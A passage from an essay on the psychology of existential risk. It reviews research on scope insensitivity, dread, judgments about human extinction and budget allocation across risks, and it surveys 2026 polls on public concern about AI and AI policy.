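A theory called decision by sampling does without a built-in sense of how bad a number of deaths is. It holds that people judge a quantity by its rank among comparable cases drawn from memory. Olivola and Sagara applied it to death tolls in 2009. As Moat, Olivola and colleagues (2016), in *Searching Choices*, explain, a person who hears of a disaster recalls a sample of others and compares the new death toll with each of them:

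*shock = (remembered tolls that are no larger) / (all remembered tolls)*

Suppose someone recalls eight events that killed 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 30, 200 and 3,000 people.

| New death toll | Remembered tolls it equals or exceeds | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 5/8 |
| 100 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 30 | 6/8 |
| 1,000 | All except 3,000 | 7/8 |
| Ten million | All eight | 8/8 |
| Eight billion | All eight | 8/8 |

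The first ten deaths take this person more than halfway to the greatest possible shock, and the next 90 add only an eighth. Deaths beyond 3,000 add nothing, so the death of everyone on Earth ranks the same as a war that kills ten million.

The pattern depends on people remembering many small disasters and few large ones. Olivola and Sagara found that small death tolls outnumbered large ones in official records of natural and industrial disasters, in news headlines, and in the events people recalled when asked. Large death tolls were more common in the headlines than in the official records.

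They also tested whether changing the comparison cases changes people's choices. In a typical problem, people choose between a programme under which 20 people will certainly die and one with a 50% chance that 40 will die and a 50% chance that nobody will. The person above gives 20 deaths a shock of 5/8 and 40 deaths a shock of 6/8. Half of 6/8 is 3/8, which is less than 5/8, so this person prefers the gamble.

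Suppose another person remembers tolls of 1, 10, 25, 30, 35, 38, 200 and 3,000. For them, 20 deaths rank only 2/8, while 40 still rank 6/8. The gamble's average shock is again 3/8, but the certain loss is now less shocking, so this person chooses it. Both people follow the same rule and face the same options. Olivola and Sagara shifted choices of this kind by manipulating the death tolls that people observed. A fixed scale of value would not predict that shift.

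A comparison of countries gave a similar result. People in India and Indonesia, where disasters with large death tolls are more common, were less willing to gamble with lives than people in Japan and the United States. Olivola (British Academy Review, 2010) suggests that people used to mass deaths find a medium-sized disaster less shocking but are better at telling large ones apart. The four countries differ in many other ways, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison.

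The theory doesn't specify which cases a person will treat as comparable. Someone who thinks of the world wars when they hear about an AI catastrophe will have tolls in the tens of millions in their sample, so ten million deaths may no longer rank highest. But no event in human history has killed close to eight billion people, so whatever history a person knows, tolls far smaller than extinction will already rank highest.

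Under the power law with *β* at 0.32, eight billion deaths should feel about 8.5 times as bad as ten million, whereas decision by sampling can give the two tolls equal weight. This difference matters a great deal for existential risk, and experiments with tolls in the tens or hundreds cannot show which prediction is correct.

### Dread and the social circle

People fear some dangers much more than their death tolls would suggest. They tend to dread plane crashes, epidemics and nuclear accidents, and to worry less about car crashes and medical errors, which kill a great many people a few at a time. Psychologists call the first kind dread risks, and they seem to be set apart partly by their potential to kill many people within a short period. An AI catastrophe seems to qualify as a dread risk, which is a reason to expect people to fear it more than an equally deadly but gradual danger.

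Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, tested how fear grows with the number of deaths. They told people that a disease, an earthquake or a leak of poisonous fumes would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and asked how afraid they would be on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, with 83 Spanish students, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. The other experiments found much the same pattern, though two of them had only 30 participants divided among the three death tolls.

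The results rule out some simple explanations. Average fear of 100 deaths never exceeded 8, so there was room on the scale for higher ratings. People also rated 1,000 as a larger number than 100, and said losing €1,000 would upset them more than losing €100.

Their own explanation is that fear peaks when a danger could kill about as many people as a person knows. In one experiment, people's social circles had a median size of 77, and their fear would peak at a median of 100 deaths. For most of human history, someone who lost their whole band might have died alone, and the deaths of strangers would have made little further difference to their survival.

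The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that for the pattern. People whose circles were smaller than the median typically said that 40 deaths would make them most afraid, compared with 150 for everyone else. But the correlation between circle size and that number of deaths was only 0.11, which could easily have arisen by chance. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people may respond to the size of a typical circle more than to their own. But 100 is also a round number, and decision by sampling would predict some flattening at about that level, since most remembered death tolls are small.

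In the researchers' last experiment, German students feared a disease in Germany more than one in Egypt. Their fear of the disease in Germany rose between 10 and 100 deaths and then levelled off, while their fear of the one in Egypt stayed low whatever the number. The researchers therefore distinguish dread from numbing, which they regard as a feature of concern for distant strangers. A danger to all of humanity would threaten a person's own social circle as well as everyone else's. If people believe in such a danger, this account implies that they should dread it as much as they can dread anything, but no more than a disaster that would destroy their town.

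### A response fitted to ordinary disasters

These theories support much of the ecological critics' case. If most disasters that people hear about kill fewer than 100, it is useful to distinguish sharply between 5 deaths and 50, and wasteful to reserve most of the scale for events that almost never happen. A home thermometer covers ordinary temperatures for the same reason. The social-circle account also gives a reason why a fear that stops growing at about 100 deaths could have helped people survive.

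Yet the same theories imply that, at the death tolls that matter for existential risk, the response changes little or not at all as the toll rises. The critics' explanation of why the habit works for ordinary disasters also explains why it fails for larger ones, so the ecological account and Yudkowsky's argument support each other on this point.

Defenders of ecological rationality must also name the goal that a habit serves. A person who wants to escape a flood has little need to know whether it will kill 1,000 people or 10,000, because they should leave in either case. A government that wants to save as many lives as it can with a limited budget does need to know. Responding the same way to both death tolls may therefore suit the person's goal but serve the government's poorly.

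People with a flat response can still care a lot about extinction. In the example above, extinction receives the highest possible shock, but it can lose priority to smaller, more likely disasters. Suppose the same person weights each shock by the probability of the disaster. A 1% chance of extinction scores 0.01 × 8/8, or 0.01, while a 2% chance of a disaster that kills 3,000 people scores 0.02. They will give the smaller disaster twice the priority, although its expected death toll is 60 and that of extinction is 80 million. Scope insensitivity therefore supports premise 4 mainly as a claim about priorities.

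This person might judge the two dangers differently when comparing them side by side, as the students did in ranking treatments for disease. But people rarely compare risks this way. News stories usually describe one danger at a time, and a voter may never see the chance of an AI catastrophe next to the chance of a flood.

### Whether value should rise with the numbers

Experiments can show how people respond to larger death tolls, but deciding how much worse those tolls are requires a moral judgment, which psychologists often make in passing. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues hold that "a life is a life", so saving 200 people is normally worth twice as much as saving 100, however many others are in danger. This view is plausible because a refugee in a camp of 250,000 loses just as much by dying as one in a camp of 11,000.

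Some philosophers doubt that numbers matter in this simple way, because they deny that separate people's losses add up to a larger loss that anyone suffers. Ord and Yudkowsky think that extinction is worse than the number of deaths suggests, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On their view, the step from nearly everyone dying to everyone dying should count for far more than the few extra deaths. Whether people see it that way is a separate empirical question.

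This disagreement affects how much of the observed behaviour counts as a bias. People who believe that value rises in proportion to the number of lives will find an error in almost every study described here, including those that Carson regards as showing sensitivity. The drinking-water payments will be acceptable to anyone who asks only that more deaths be worse than fewer. But a response that treats eight billion deaths as no worse than ten million fails even this undemanding standard, and few people on either side of the dispute over biases would defend it as a moral view.

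## Experiments on how people judge human extinction

Yudkowsky had to argue from studies of other subjects, such as floods and oil ponds, but several groups of researchers have since run experiments on how people think about extinction itself. They asked participants how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, how much priority it deserves, and how they would divide a budget to prevent it.

### Whether extinction is much worse than near-extinction

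The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to test whether people care about humanity's future or mainly about those who would die. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the 99% war and extinction. Parfit thought the second difference was bigger, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing.

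In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a version of this test in studies with about 2,500 people. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Of 257 British participants who read only the bare descriptions, 83% ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked this group which difference was greater. Only 23% chose the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. The researchers describe people who gave this answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

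Decision by sampling predicts that someone who hears of only one death toll would be equally shocked by either. Yet when the outcomes were side by side, most people could see that extinction was worse.

The majority's answer about the differences is also correct if only deaths count. In a world of eight billion people, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. By the usual norm in research on scope insensitivity, the first 6.4 billion deaths are four times as bad as the other 1.6 billion. The answer is a mistake only if the loss of future generations also matters a great deal.

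Other participants read altered versions of the three outcomes. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| What participants read | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare descriptions | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
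| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| A promise of a very long, happy future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterility versions give people less reason to dwell on human deaths, and in Britain both roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. But the zebra result may instead arise because people value an animal species as a whole and humans as individuals. The sterility version avoids this problem, but its effect in the US sample was small enough to be due to chance.

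The reminder provides the best evidence that people had overlooked something, because it roughly doubled the share in both countries. But it also told them that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe, which some may have doubted. A person who expects the survivors to die out anyway has little reason to think one catastrophe much worse than the other. Telling people that the future would be happy changed the facts they were judging even more. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people on average expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse, which is a sensible response to what they believed would be lost.

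Half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad even after the reminder, so forgetting about the future can't explain their answers. They may value the future less than Parfit did. When asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the 183 Americans gave an average answer close to the midpoint of the scale. Someone who thinks extra happy people do not improve the world can consistently hold that extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills. Philosophers defend both positions, so the ecological critics' objection to disputed norms is strong here.

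In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China and found that a sizeable minority did not call extinction bad.

| | US, July 2022 | China, February 2023 | US, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 185 | 143 | 251 |
| Extinction in the next 100 years would be bad | 69% | 70% | 66% |
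| It would be neither good nor bad | 25% | 21% | 27% |
| It would be good | 7% | 9% | 7% |
| Median estimate of its chance | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Put the chance at 1% or more | 74% | 76% | 77% |

The surveys suggest that only a few people agree with those in Yudkowsky's anecdote who say that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. More people are indifferent to extinction than approve of it, and most think it would be bad.

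### How likely people think it is

If these answers reflect what people believe, they are a problem for premise 4, the claim that people's habits of judgement lower their concern. A 5% chance that eight billion people will die amounts to an expected toll of 400 million, so people who give that estimate are hardly failing to imagine an unprecedented disaster. The Chinese median was higher, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

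The public's estimate is also close to that of specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. From June to October, participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and wrote explanations for one another. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be scored soon enough to reward accuracy, the organisers offered bonuses partly for predicting other participants' answers. They also asked about nearer dates so that they could check accuracy later.

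According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to what either group would say about AI now. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also caution that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to anticipate unprecedented events.

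Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 5%. The institute then asked the same group again in a different format. It showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the *X* in "a 1-in-*X* chance" of extinction.

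| Median chance by 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, asked for odds after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Since 5% is 1 in 20, the public's median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000.

### Whether people hold a stable belief

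The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from this result which mattered. People may think of percentages as numbers between 1 and 99, and associate odds with lotteries. The list of rare events may have anchored their answers to lower numbers, or it may have taught them how small a probability can be. Being asked twice could also have suggested to them that their first answer was wrong.

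Ezra Karger, who led the research, described a follow-up in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. This suggests that the examples were at least part of the cause. A cleaner test would ask one group for percentages and another for odds, and show examples to only half of each group. Some lists could contain rare events and others common ones.

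Researchers can measure a cognitive bias only if people's judgements stay roughly the same when the question format changes. Suppose the true chance of extinction by 2100 were 1 in 1,000. The public's estimate would then be 50 times too high when given as a percentage (5%) and 15,000 times too low when given as odds (1 in 15 million), so Premise 4 would be false on the first questionnaire and true on the second. Neither figure can therefore prove the sceptic's claim that people are already alarmed or the campaigner's claim that they are complacent.

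People may still hold a stable but imprecise belief about the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might write 5% on a scale from 0 to 100 and pick the smallest odds on a list, meaning the same thing both times. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it causes extinction at about 15%. The ratio between risks also varied much less across answer formats than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and half of it when they answered in odds.

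Answers to other questions in the same survey imply different probabilities. In a post written with the institute, Bridget Williams reports that the public's median year for human extinction was 2500. If the yearly risk were constant and reached a total of 50% by 2500, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 11%, which is fairly close to the 5% and far from 1 in 15 million. But the public's median for the number of people still to be born was only 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that number in about 70 years, which puts its end in the 2090s. These medians come from separate questions, so no one person need have held all these views. Still, they are hard to explain if most people had worked out how long they expect humanity to last.

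This fits the ecological critics' complaint that the way researchers ask a question can create an apparent error. But the Linda problem had a correct answer, which asking about frequencies helped many people find, whereas nobody knows which format brings people closer to the truth about extinction. Karger hopes to find out by testing formats on rare events with known probabilities, such as deaths from bee stings. These tests could show which format helps people express small probabilities, but people might still lack the knowledge to estimate the risk from AI.

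### How much priority it deserves

People's views on what should be done about extinction may be more informative than the probabilities they give. In the 2022 US survey by Coleman and colleagues, 92% of respondents thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and 63% agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. Respondents' median estimate was that the world spends 2% of its income on this, and they thought it should spend 11%.

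The 2024 survey gave a different impression. When people ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But people disagreed sharply about extinction. Its ranks varied more than they would have if everyone had ranked the issues at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

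Numbing weakened when students ranked disease treatments side by side, but here extinction seemed less urgent in a comparison than it did alone. This may be because ten thousand and twenty thousand lives saved are on the same scale, whereas a person who weighs extinction against homelessness must also decide how a possible future disaster compares with present suffering.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, and most people in both countries gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk. These answers seem to explain the low ranking, since they suggest that people think extinction is serious but not likely enough to come first. However, a 30% chance implies an expected death toll of 2.4 billion, and it is unclear why anyone would set the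 threshold so high. The wording experiment suggests that people may use 30% loosely to mean "fairly likely".

Two experiments then tested whether people rank extinction by comparing its likelihood with such a threshold. In the first, run in January 2023 with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by considering a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This was meant to emphasise how much larger extinction is, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. But when participants divided resources between preventing extinction and five current problems, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the two groups' averages were 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily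 be due to chance.

In the other experiment, half of the 568 participants took a 10 to 15 minute course on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size. Most of them learned the method, with 85% solving at least two of three practice problems. The course changed neither their thresholds nor their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more people than before put that chance below their threshold. At least for priorities, this counts against Yudkowsky's view that people err because they do not know how to do better.

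Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may have fixed priorities and give thresholds only because a researcher asks for them. They also say that people may care more about those alive today, or may doubt that anyone could find a project that works. There is some reason to doubt that the priorities are fixed, because the control group in the first experiment and the untrained people in the second answered nearly the same question just two months apart, yet the first group averaged +0.54 and the second −0.68. The first group leaned towards preventing extinction and the second towards current problems.

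### Dividing a budget between risks

Most of these disputes turn on what people ought to value or believe. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, largely avoided them by giving people the probabilities and the goal. Participants had a budget to divide between several independent risks, any one of which could end humanity. Their task was to make it as likely as possible that humanity survived them all:

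*chance of survival = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)*

For each risk *i*:

- *sᵢ* is the chance of surviving it if nobody spends anything on it.
- *vᵢ* is the share of the budget that goes to it. The shares add up to 1.
- *aᵢ* is its addressability, or how much the chance of surviving it would rise if it received the whole budget.

Humanity has to survive every risk, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. This makes it more valuable to work on a risk that humanity will probably not survive. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% by five percentage points, to 9%, gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the 40% by 40 points, to 80%, gives only 3.2%.

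The best division depends on the ratio *sᵢ/aᵢ*, which Elga and colleagues call complacency. A little extra money for risk *i* improves the overall chance of survival in proportion to

*aᵢ / (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ) = 1 / (sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ)*

Each dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest value of *sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ*. Spending on that risk raises its value until it matches the next lowest, and from then on the two should share the money equally, until they draw level with another risk or the money runs out. If *k* risks end up with funding, each of them receives

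*vᵢ = 1/k + (average ratio of the funded risks − sᵢ/aᵢ)*

If two risks have survival chances of 0.4 and 0.8, and each has an addressability of 0.1, their ratios are 4 and 8. Spending the whole budget on the more dangerous risk would raise its ratio only from 4 to 5, still below 8, so that risk should receive everything.

| Division of the budget | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.32 |
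| Everything on the safer risk | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| An even split | 0.45 × 0.85 | 0.3825 |
| Everything on the more dangerous risk | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |

The best division is sometimes less extreme. If the chances of surviving two risks are 0.3 and 0.45, and both have an addressability of 0.5, the ratios are 0.6 and 0.9. The formula gives 65% of the budget to the more dangerous risk and 35% to the other, which raises the chance of surviving each to 0.625.

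Across two experiments, 2,072 Americans worked on problems of this kind, dividing an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They received a flat fee, so a good answer earned them nothing extra. Their answers differed from the best division in two ways.

Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if three risks get equal shares. In the first experiment, the best divisions averaged 0.83 and participants' divisions averaged 1.03. Some of this evenness may come from averaging over participants. For example, if half of them put everything on one risk and half put everything on another, the average would be an even split between the two, even though no participant divided the money that way.

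They also gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. To measure this, the researchers fitted a simple model in which people consider survival and addressability separately instead of taking their ratio. Each risk gets a score:

*wᵢ = −βₛ × sᵢ/(sum of all s) + βₐ × aᵢ/(sum of all a)*

Its share of the budget is then proportional to *e* raised to the power *wᵢ*. The weights that best fitted people's answers were 0.97 for survival (*βₛ*) and 2.39 for addressability (*βₐ*). The weights that produced divisions closest to the best ones were 3.63 for survival and 2.98 for addressability. People therefore gave survival only about a quarter of the weight it needed, and addressability about four-fifths.

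Difficulty with the arithmetic does not seem to be the main cause. In the second experiment, the researchers told one group by how much spending would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, and told another group the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance. In the two-risk example, these factors would be 1.25 for the more dangerous risk and 1.125 for the safer one, which makes the better choice easy to see. Giving people the factors hardly changed how they divided the budget. But 59% of those given the factors failed a check that they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other groups, so many of them probably did not understand what the factors meant.

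The ecological critics' objection to disputed norms has much less force here. Participants knew that the standard was survival, and they did not have to value future generations, accept a disputed probability or guess what a word meant. The results concern how people divide a budget, not how large a budget they want, so they do not show that people neglect existential risk as a whole. But if AI is the danger humanity is least likely to survive, people who judge this way would give it too small a share.

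The critics can still ask how much the mistake lowers the chance of survival. In the two-risk example, the best division raises that chance by 0.08 and an even split raises it by 0.0625, which is 78% of the possible gain. Someone who followed the model of people's actual choices would put about 58% on the more dangerous risk and achieve 82% of the gain. Simple rules do worse when the risks differ more. Suppose one risk has a survival chance of 0.05 and an addressability of 0.5, and the other has 0.9 and 0.05. The best division raises overall survival from 0.045 to 0.495, but an even split raises it only to about 0.28, achieving little more than half of the possible gain.

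The critics could also point out that nobody knows these numbers outside an experiment. A funder who puts everything on one risk may choose the wrong one. In the first example, that mistake would leave humanity with a 0.36 chance of survival, which is worse than the even split. Concentrating the money is better there only if the funder is more than 56% sure of having identified the greater risk. Elga and colleagues also assumed that the last dollar does as much good as the first, which they acknowledge is usually unrealistic. Diminishing returns would strengthen the case for spreading the money. Without diminishing returns, though, the even split is best only for a funder who can barely tell which risk is greater. In the example where the risks differ more, being 52% sure is enough to justify putting everything on one of them.

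## Whether the public neglects AI risk, and other explanations

Elga and colleagues told their participants how likely each disaster was. Nobody can do that for the real world, so premise 1, the claim that people respond to existential risk less than its size warrants, is harder to test. The premise is also ambiguous, because neglect can mean judging the probability too low, worrying too little, giving the risk too low a priority, or devoting too little money and effort to it. Someone can think an AI catastrophe likely without worrying about it, worry about it without ranking it above the price of food, or rank it first and still do nothing about it.

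### Belief and worry

American voters' stated estimates of extinction risk from AI are not obviously too low. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. If "likely" means more than 50%, over a quarter of voters put the risk at least ten times higher than the median researcher did. The researchers may have been wrong, and they answered before three years of rapid progress. Estimates of extinction risk also vary greatly with the wording of the question. Still,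 a claim that the public underestimates the risk would need a better benchmark than the 2023 survey.

Worry is widespread too. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published in September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In one of them, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

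Roser reasonably takes the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll to be people who believe there is a risk to human survival, but a person who puts the risk at 1% can be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, 41% were and 45% were not. That question did not mention AI, so the change from "could potentially" to "will" may not explain the whole difference. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said AI agents doing so on their own. Many of the worried may therefore have been thinking of weapons and criminals rather than machines that escape control.

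Even so, these figures fit poorly with the claim that people stay calm about disasters without precedent. A bias common to all human minds also can't by itself explain why concern has changed so unevenly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups were watching the same technology, but they may have watched different news or trusted different politicians.

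### Priority

In the June poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain adds that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and did name it, or roughly 7% of the 27% who thought extinction likely. Among the other 73% of voters, about 5% named AI. Rounding could move both the 7% and the 5% by a few points, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter called it a top issue.

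Perhaps many people who chose "likely" had no firm belief. But whether people name something as a top election issue is also an odd measure of how much they care about it. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 adults in May to name the country's most important problem, 26% named the government or poor leadership and 15% the cost of living. Fewer than 0.5% named the advance of computers or technology, the nearest category to AI. Terrorism also got less than 0.5%, the environment 1% and education 2%, yet few people would conclude that Americans do not care about terrorism or schools. People answer the question with what has gone wrong lately, and in October voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

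A fairer test is to ask people to name the likely causes of extinction themselves. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to end humanity in the next 100 years, and compared the answers with those from a 2023 poll that gave respondents a list to choose from.

| Cause of extinction | Named unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
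|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

People in the 2023 poll typically picked two causes instead of three, which should have lowered every figure in the right-hand column, but the figure for AI nearly doubled. Elsey and Moss suggest this may be because people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, or because they think of it but fear looking silly. Only the first explanation would be an effect of availability. Researchers could distinguish between the two by asking people what they think *others* would answer, which removes the embarrassment.

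A quarter of the British sample named asteroids or something similar, although no one has ever seen an asteroid destroy a city. People can evidently think of a danger that has no precedent in human history, perhaps in this case because they learn about the dinosaurs at school. The 9% figure for AI is more than two years old, and a survey today might well find a higher one.

### Money and action

Ord measured neglect mainly by money, which is the hardest measure to use for AI. There is no agreed total for spending on AI safety, partly because much of the work has two purposes. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Even if we had an exact total, and it was less than people spend on ice cream, that would not establish neglect unless we also knew what more money would achieve.

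American agencies that weigh the costs of regulations value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. A programme that cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save, on average, 34,000 of the country's 340 million people. That would make it worth $340 billion to Americans alone. If it cut the chance by one in a billion, it would be worth $3.4 million. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore disagree by a factor of 100,000 about how much to spend, because one of them doubts that anybody knows how to reduce it.

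The public may also think more is already being done than really is. The Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so that would be over $2 trillion, not far short of what governments spend on their armed forces. Unless they were counting most of climate policy, they greatly overestimated the spending, which gives them less reason to demand action. Researchers could test this by telling half of a sample how little is spent on a particular risk and seeing whether that half wants more done than the other half does.

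Most people say they want stricter AI policy than they are getting. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. Thirty percent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47% thought they should slow down. Telling a pollster this takes little effort, but people have also acted on some AI issues. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that data centres took a prominent role in major races before the midterm elections, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72% opposed having one built in their community. This fits the availability heuristic, because a data centre is easy to picture, but people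 may also act because a few hundred angry residents can stop one from being built.

Premise 1 is therefore doubtful for Americans if it concerns belief or worry. It is more plausible if it concerns priority and action, because there is a wide gap between what people say about the danger and what they do about it. But such a gap can have many causes besides bias.

### Causes in the mind and in politics

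In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to both psychological and political causes. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders who share a pasture each gain by adding animals, but together they use up the grass. Communities can learn from such damage and agree on rules. Wiener argues that rare catastrophes are different because societies get no chance to learn from them.

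Wiener names three main causes of neglect. Two of them, "unavailability" and mass numbing, are versions of availability and scope insensitivity. The third, underdeterrence, doesn't require bias. The law discourages harm partly by making those responsible pay afterwards, but a catastrophe could cost far more than they own, or destroy the courts. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $1,000 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 trillion. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected payment is $10 billion, a thousandth of the expected damage. Its managers could know all these figures and still find the risk profitable.

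Wiener also expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar hazards. Polls on AI in 2026 do not clearly fit this prediction. The public worries a great deal but shows no sign of treating the matter as urgent. Politics and incentives explain this more easily than a failure to imagine the danger does.

### Small gains from acting alone

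Protection against extinction helps everyone, whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the chance of extinction by one in 1,000, and each dollar does equal good. A $100 donation then cuts the chance by one in ten billion. If the donor values their own life at $10 million, that reduction is worth a tenth of a cent to them. But across eight billion people, the donation saves 0.8 lives on average, which would make it one of the best uses of $100 in the world. A person who cares only about their own survival therefore has no reason to give, however accurately they judge the risk.

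Most people care about others to some degree, so this can't be the full explanation. But it makes a different prediction from the bias explanation. People who see the danger but have little to gain from acting alone should refuse to donate but still vote for a tax that everyone has to pay, while people who don't feel the danger should refuse both. The 86% support for safety standards fits the first pattern, but in a stronger test, researchers would ask people to accept a specific cost, such as $200 a year in higher prices, and vary whether everyone else had to pay it too.

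Voting gives people equally little influence over AI policy. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% agreed with neither party's policies on AI. People who worry about AI may leave it off their list of voting issues because they see no difference between the candidates. Politicians, in turn, hear little about it. Only 6% of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. If this is the obstacle, AI should rise quickly up voters' lists wherever two candidates take clearly different positions on it, whereas such a difference would not remove a bias.

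### Little reason to study the question

A voter who spends 50 hours reading about AI safety will almost certainly not change the result of an election or anything else. Economists call it rational ignorance when people don't learn about a subject because doing so would take more time and effort than it's worth to them. If this explains public views of AI, those views should be shallow and change readily once information is easy to get.

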